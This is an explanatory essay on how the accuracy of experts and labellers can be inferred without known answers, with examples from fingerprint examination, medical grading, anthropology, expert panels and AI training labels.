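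The Inspector General's 2011 review describes the new rules. Examiners must record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's, and use a separate photograph to mark anything they notice later. Supervisors now choose the verifiers. Ordinary verifiers still know that a colleague has made an identification. But when a case depends on a conclusion about a single print, someone on another team also examines unmarked photographs without knowing the result. This *blind verification* covers exclusions and inconclusive results too, so the person doing it cannot assume that the prints match.

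Examiners told the reviewers that they could not guess their colleagues' conclusions. Disagreement had been extremely unusual but became more familiar, and all the examiners interviewed had been involved in at least a few cases of it. The laboratory said it had issued no report with a known false identification or exclusion since 2004, but most such errors would be discovered only if the true source were identified.

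Separate judgements are also useful when a laboratory combines them. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021) found in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* that pooling several people's decisions reduces differences in accuracy and in how readily they favour one answer. This held in five fields, including fingerprint examination. With pooling, the outcome for a suspect depends less on which examiner gets the case.

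Blind verification keeps the first verdict from influencing the verifier, but similar prints can still mislead both examiners. If an examiner working alone had a 50% chance of mistaking Daoud's print for Mayfield's, one blind verifier would have missed Green's error half the time, and two would both have missed it a quarter of the time.

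## Whether accuracy can be inferred without an answer key

If two fingerprint examiners disagree about a print, blind verification doesn't show which of them is right. Statisticians have tried to find out from the judgements alone. When several experts judge the same cases, the pattern of who agrees with whom can reveal how accurate each expert is, if certain assumptions hold.

### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

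*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the best-known technique for inferring accuracy without an answer key. It was meant to estimate how often doctors make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true entries. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses the original data, in which five anaesthetists used a standard form and a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

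The method has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each expert makes each kind of error.
3. Use those error rates to calculate a new probability for every possible answer, which gives more weight to the experts who seem more accurate.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the figures no longer change.

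In step 3, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

(share of cases whose answer is k) × (each expert's rate of giving the judgement observed when the answer is k, multiplied together)

Suppose three doctors each say whether the same 1,000 patients have a disease. Half the patients have it. Doctor A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%, and their errors are independent. The hospital doesn't know how accurate each doctor is. It knows only that all three agree about 440 patients, that A disagrees with the other two about 120, B about 140 and C about 300.

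If the hospital first treats the majority's answers as correct, A appears to be right 88% of the time, B 86% and C 70%. At these rates, for the 120 patients on whom A disagrees with both B and C, the majority is only about twice as likely to be right as A. In the next round, each of those patients therefore counts as two thirds of a correct answer for B and for C, and one third for A.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
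|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| Estimate after one round | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", takes many rounds to settle, but its final estimates are correct. By the end, the hospital would side with A even when both colleagues disagree, because A is right about 72 of those 120 patients. Overall accuracy rises from 87.6% with majority voting to 90%. Asking A alone would do just as well, but the hospital would have to know in advance that A was the best doctor.

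To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that half the patients are ill and that each doctor is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients. The full method estimates the share of patients who are ill and each doctor's accuracy on both groups, so it can detect that one anaesthetist tends to rate patients as healthier than they are. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling data with AI models, recommends the method over majority voting when judges make different kinds of error.

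### Why agreement rates can reveal accuracy

The three doctors' accuracies can also be found directly. If two doctors with independent errors are right with probabilities p and q, the formula for decision similarity gives their rate of agreement, and rearranging it gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

A and B agree on 74% of the patients, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, so the left-hand side is 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 respectively. Multiplying the two values involving A and dividing by the value for B and C gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for A. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time.

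But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8. It leads to a solution in which A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and every probable answer is reversed. The two solutions fit the data equally well. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) makes the same point about a general version of the model, where exchanging the two true labels leaves the observations unchanged. Anyone using the method must assume something about the judges to choose between the solutions, for instance that a particular judge says yes more often when the answer is yes than when it is no. The software by Pullin and colleagues starts from a weak assumption that each rater picks the right category 60% of the time.

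The rate at which two doctors agree is not enough to determine how accurate each one is, because different pairs of accuracies can produce the same rate. Adding more patients of the same kind would not help. Hanada and Futami prove that two doctors can be enough if the patients fall into two groups with different proportions of positive cases, such as those with high and low risk scores, and each doctor makes errors at the same rates in both groups.

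### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists developed a similar method for interviews. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, consider a researcher who knows neither the answers to the questions nor which local people are knowledgeable. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares the theory to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

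In the theory, a person's *competence*, D, is the probability of knowing the answer to a question. A person who doesn't know it guesses evenly among the L options, so the chance of a correct answer is D + (1 − D) / L. Someone with a competence of 0.7 will get 76% of five-option questions right, 70% from knowledge and 6% by luck. Two people's answers match if both know the answer, and otherwise match only by luck, so their rate of matching is

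D1 × D2 + (1 − D1 × D2) / L

On yes-or-no questions, doctors A and B would have competences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the formula again predicts that they will agree 74% of the time. The researcher estimates each person's competence from how often their answers match other people's, then gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. Romney and colleagues report good results with as few as four people on familiar subjects.

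In a study of the Aguaruna, an anthropologist led people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Women agreed with one another more than men did, and the people who agreed most with the group also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. He concluded that agreement showed knowledge.

That conclusion is safer for names than for most expert judgements. If nearly all Aguaruna speakers call a plant by one name, that is its name, and a botanist could not show them to be wrong. If they all believed that the plant cured fever, the same analysis would accurately identify their belief without showing whether the plant cured fever. Romney and colleagues state explicitly that they are looking for the correct cultural answer.

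### What happens when errors are not independent

Both methods assume that, given the correct answer to a question, judges' answers are independent of one another. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Cultural consensus theory makes two other assumptions, that each question has the same right answer for everyone and that all questions are equally hard.

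Cases are rarely equally hard in practice, and hard ones make experts err together. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add the difficulty of each case to the Dawid–Skene model for this reason. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes a simpler version with one number for each judge's ability and one for how easy each case is:

chance of a correct judgement = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

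A judge with an ability of 2 will be right 88% of the time when easiness is 1, 50% of the time when it is 0, and only 12% of the time when it is −1, which makes the case wicked. If most good judges say yes to a case, it could be an easy case whose answer is yes or a wicked case whose answer is no. This judge would say yes 88% of the time in either situation, so we can't tell from the judgements which it is.

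Some kinds of dependence between judges can sometimes be detected from their answers alone. With four judges, a statistician can estimate accuracies from each group of three. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes comparing these estimates, on the conjecture that they will conflict when errors are strongly correlated and agree otherwise. This could reveal a misconception that two doctors share but their colleagues do not.

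A misconception that all the experts share would go undetected. The scouts who judge baseball players by their looks, for example, each read those looks correctly 90% of the time. The judgments of any three scouts would yield the same estimate, and the Dawid–Skene method would put each scout's accuracy at 90%. But that is their accuracy at judging looks, and their predictions of players' success could still be no better than chance.

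Comparing each judge with the group has the same limit. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery*, generalise the finding that accurate people decide alike, and call it the Anna Karenina principle after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. For numerical estimates, they prove that a judge's average squared distance from the others should equal

judge's mean squared error + others' mean squared error − 2 × (judge's bias × others' average bias)

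If the group's average bias is zero, the last term disappears, and the judges closest to the others are the most accurate. In an example adapted from theirs, the truth is 0 but almost everybody answers 1. One dissenter answers −1 and another answers 3. Both are 2 away from the group, so they look equally unreliable, although their squared errors are 1 and 9.

### A proof about agreement

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves how far the problem extends. It studies AI agents that sort through documents or scientific papers and pass the promising ones to a human assessor, whose verdict counts as the truth. The paper assumes that the agents all see the truth through a common representation, Z, which in the baseball example is a player's looks. Once Z is known, the agents' outputs add no information about the right answer.

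Take any rule for combining the judgements, such as a majority vote. For a given Z, let g be the chance that the rule says yes, and let t be the chance that the true answer is yes. The rule is then right with probability

g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − t)

The judgements depend on g but not on t. Changing t from 0 to 1 would change the rule's accuracy from 1 − g to g without altering how often any pattern of judgements occurs. Statistics calculated from the judgements alone therefore cannot distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, however many judgements there are. When eleven scouts vote on a player who looks athletic, g is about 99.97%, so the same votes are consistent with any accuracy between 0.03% and 99.97%.

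The theorem also sets a minimum error rate. For each Z, even the best rule is wrong with probability t or 1 − t, whichever is smaller. Adding agents cannot lower the average of these probabilities while Z stays the same. This is why extra scouts could not raise accuracy above 80% when looks matched success for 80% of players.

The proof applies to people as well as machines. For a human panel, Z can stand for all the evidence its members had. The assumption is then easy to accept, because experts have access to the truth only through evidence. The result about agreement therefore applies to almost any panel. The minimum error rate applies less widely, because a new member may bring new evidence, as Tjio and Levan did with better slides of human chromosomes. Adding cytologists who looked at the old slides would not have changed Z, so the minimum would have stayed the same.

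The theorem allows t to take any value, including values that an informed outsider would reject. A doctor who sees a bone sticking out of a leg can be confident that the leg is broken, and so can the patient. Chang and Zhang show that such confidence must come from knowing how the evidence relates to the truth, not from counting the doctors who agree. They likewise explain that the Dawid–Skene method can recover error rates relative to Z, but that the assumption that Z is the truth can't be tested from the outputs.

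Their remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that the agents rejected. In their example, three AI reviewers forward 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Checking a random 192 of the other 800 would give an estimate of how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed, to within about 50 papers with 95% confidence. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of reviewers. A hospital could similarly follow up a random sample of the patients whom all its radiologists had cleared, instead of learning only about those they sent for a biopsy.

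### The surprisingly popular answer

Another approach is to ask people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% say no, but most of them realise the question is misleading, and they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%.

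| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 86% |
| No | 40% | 14% |

"No" is much more popular than people expected, so the method correctly selects it over the majority's answer.

The method relies on people overestimating how many others will choose a wrong answer. For example, 60% of people wrongly say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but perhaps 95% would say so if it were true. Someone unsure whether it is true should predict a figure between 60% and 95%, so the average prediction will be above the actual 60%. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

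Chang and Zhang's theorem still applies to the predictions, because they too depend only on the evidence. The method works by adding the assumption that people know roughly how others would answer in either world. This is reasonable for a well-known misconception like the Philadelphia one, where those who know the answer also know why others get it wrong.

Inferring accuracy from a surprisingly popular answer, one that more people give than respondents predicted, is less reasonable when a whole field is mistaken and nobody suspects it. If every cytologist in 1940 had answered that humans have 48 chromosomes and expected the others to agree, no answer would have been surprisingly popular. A few people who had counted 46 and knew that their colleagues believed in 48 could have changed the result, but only by answering 46, and the team that kept finding 46 in liver cells abandoned its study.

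The method can also favour cranks. Suppose 97% of experts say yes and expect 99% agreement, while 3% say no and expect 97% of their colleagues to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 98.9%, which is higher than the actual 97%, so "no" is surprisingly popular. The figures would be the same whether the 3% had made a discovery or were cranks whose numbers the others underestimated.

### Forty panels with known answers

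Statistical theory cannot show how often expert panels are accurate enough for their agreement to be useful. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels in which a total of 698 experts estimated 586 quantities that researchers could later check. For each quantity, experts gave a central estimate and a range they said had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

Cooke measured the size of the experts' errors relative to the true values. He also measured *statistical accuracy*, which is high if the true values fall inside and outside the experts' ranges about as often as the stated probabilities imply. He counted two experts as agreeing on a central estimate if both were too high or both too low, and as agreeing on a range if both ranges contained the true value or both missed it. Agreement in this sense shows how often experts succeed or fail together, rather than how close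 their answers are. An outsider could not use any of these measures before the true values were known.

Overall, agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Panels whose central estimates more often fell on the same side of the truth had worse statistical accuracy but smaller relative errors, and neither relationship was strong.

Cooke then tested whether the experts who agreed most with their colleagues about ranges were the most accurate in their panel. The average correlation was −0.08, or practically zero, but panels differed widely. The experts who agreed most tended to be the most accurate in panels that were accurate as a whole and the least accurate in inaccurate panels. Across panels, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and the within-panel correlation of agreement with accuracy was 0.68.

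Part of this result is true by definition, since experts who agree with colleagues whose ranges usually miss the truth will usually miss it too. Cooke calls the result "hardly surprising". It is still useful evidence that both kinds of panel exist among real specialists. Kurvers and colleagues' method of choosing the people who agree most with the rest would have worked in some of these panels and backfired in others, and we can tell which only because the answers are known.

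The experts' errors were also far from independent. Cooke worked out where each true value fell within each expert's stated probabilities, and the average correlation between experts in these positions was 0.39. If that were the error correlation in Clemen and Winkler's formula, a panel of any size would give no more information than about 2.6 independent experts.

The panels' average estimates were only slightly better than those of a randomly chosen expert, and a few were wrong by enormous factors, in one case about 100 million. Choosing the expert with the best statistical accuracy in each panel gave much smaller errors, although Cooke chose and tested these experts on the same quantities, which overstates their accuracy. He advises people to "look for better experts not bigger crowds", which requires test questions with known answers.

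### Consensus labels as answer keys

Many studies in medicine have no such answers and use consensus labels instead. In *Beyond Cancer Detection* (Di Grezia, Nazzaro and colleagues, 2025), for example, five experienced radiologists independently graded the breast X-rays of 213 women for the density of the tissue and for how strongly normal tissue took up a contrast dye. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.68 for density and 0.54 for dye uptake. The radiologists then settled their disagreements by consensus, and the researchers used the agreed grades as the correct answers for both training and testing an AI system.

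If all five radiologists tended to grade a certain kind of tissue too low, the system would learn to do the same, and its low grades would be scored as correct on the test. The researchers also tested it on 500 X-rays from another collection, but those labels also came from a consensus of radiologists. That second test could reveal grading habits specific to the original five, but not those common among radiologists.

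Agreement among the radiologists rose to 0.82 with the AI system's help. More consistent grades are useful if a woman's grade decides whether she gets another scan. But five people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree more whether or not the suggestion is right, as the pathologists probably did after reading the same case history.

Breast density grades are partly a convention, like the names of manioc plants, and to that extent the profession's agreement determines which grade is correct. Doctors care about the grades mainly because dense tissue can hide tumours and is associated with a higher risk of cancer. Researchers could therefore check the grades against later cancers, which do not depend on whether radiologists agree.

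Consensus labels can also make a good predictor look bad. Suppose an AI system gives each patient in a group a 20% chance of disease, and 20% of them have it. If the radiologists' majority vote labels 30% of the group as diseased, the system will seem to underestimate the risk, and adjusting it to fit the labels will make it worse. Hanada and Futami show that majority voting does not always remove this kind of bias, and that labelling more patients generally does not either. Han and colleagues call the "gold standards" used for training AI "often biased and almost always noisy".

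The same labels can also be used to assess experts. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) considers doctors who each treat different patients, so nobody can compare their judgements of the same case. It estimates each doctor's accuracy from a large record of past decisions and a few cases with known answers, which may come from a panel of physicians. If the panel is right, this method can find inaccurate doctors with few known answers, but if the panel shares a mistake with most of the profession, a doctor who has noticed it will get a lower score.

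### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement among the people who make an answer key limits how accurate they can have been, but if they agree completely, any level of accuracy is still possible. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that counting how often each expert gives each answer can be enough to reveal such a limit.

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans, and one calls 40 positive while the other calls 10 positive. If 40 scans are truly positive, the second radiologist has found at most 10 of them. If only 10 are, the first has correctly cleared at most 60 of the 90 negative scans. Whatever the true number of positives, the radiologists cannot both be right on at least 70% of the positive scans and at least 70% of the negative ones. A hospital that required 70% on both would know, without an answer key,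 that at least one radiologist had fallen short, but not which one.

Corrada-Emmanuel compares this kind of check to a smoke alarm, which shows that something is wrong without finding the cause. He proposes that anyone who publishes an answer key made by disagreeing experts should state the highest accuracy the experts' disagreements allow. In one widely used set of comparisons between AI systems' answers, human experts agreed about 80% of the time. Two experts who agree that often cannot average more than 90% accuracy.

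That upper limit would be a useful addition to a kappa, but readers could easily mistake it for an estimate. Experts who copied one another would get the best possible figure.

### Ten experts who departed from a score in the same way

Sometimes researchers can compare experts' judgments with a formula but don't know which to trust. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten researchers to compare 200 pairs of diagrams of the energies that electrons can have in a crystal. Physicists look in such diagrams for flat bands, where the energy hardly changes with the electron's momentum, because these bands can accompany unusual magnetism or superconductivity. A computed score also measures flatness.

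The majority of the experts agreed with the score on 83% of the pairs where both had a preference. To find out whether the remaining differences were only noise, Okabe and colleagues compared the experts with one another. If two experts each depart from the score independently on 20% of pairs, they should disagree with each other on 32% of pairs (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). Of the 45 pairings of the ten experts, 44 disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicts.

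The experts therefore tended to disagree with the score on the same pairs. Some of that could come from close calls, where everyone is more likely to disagree with the score, but Okabe and colleagues report that the gap is too large for difficulty to explain. In a larger set of votes, 21% went against the score, and they estimate that only about 5% were slips.

This is good evidence of a shared criterion, but a shared bias would produce the same pattern. The reason to trust the experts is that they seem to have noticed something the score misses. The score counts a band only if it stays close to a certain energy over at least half of the diagram, whereas the experts also gave credit for shorter flat stretches. An AI model trained on their choices gave high ranks to two known materials with partly flat bands, KCo₂As₂ and CoGa, which the score would have discarded. It also ranked some new crystals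 highly, but nobody has yet made and tested them.

Okabe and colleagues had a better answer key for a different question, whether chemists can make a given crystal. They trained a model on records of which crystals chemists had already made. When shown new pairs in which only one crystal had been made, the model picked that crystal 87% of the time, compared with 74% for a common rule based on stability. Some of the crystals it rejected may be possible to make, but the records do not depend on experts' opinions of the diagrams.

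### Training on what patients report

Medical researchers had already tried replacing experts' labels with patients' reports. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that dates from the 1950s. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. An AI system trained to reproduce the grades would miss whatever they miss. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) therefore trained a system to predict the patients' own pain scores instead. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the system's predictions accounted for 43%. Most likely, the X-rays showed painful damage that the standard grades missed.

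In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) later trained AI systems on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The systems did better than chance, although a knee X-ray doesn't show what a person eats or drinks. They had picked up incidental features of the images that happened to be related to people's diets. This does not refute the finding about pain, which is far more plausible medically. But patients' pain scores can only show that a prediction is accurate, and other evidence is needed to show that the system found the cause in the knee.
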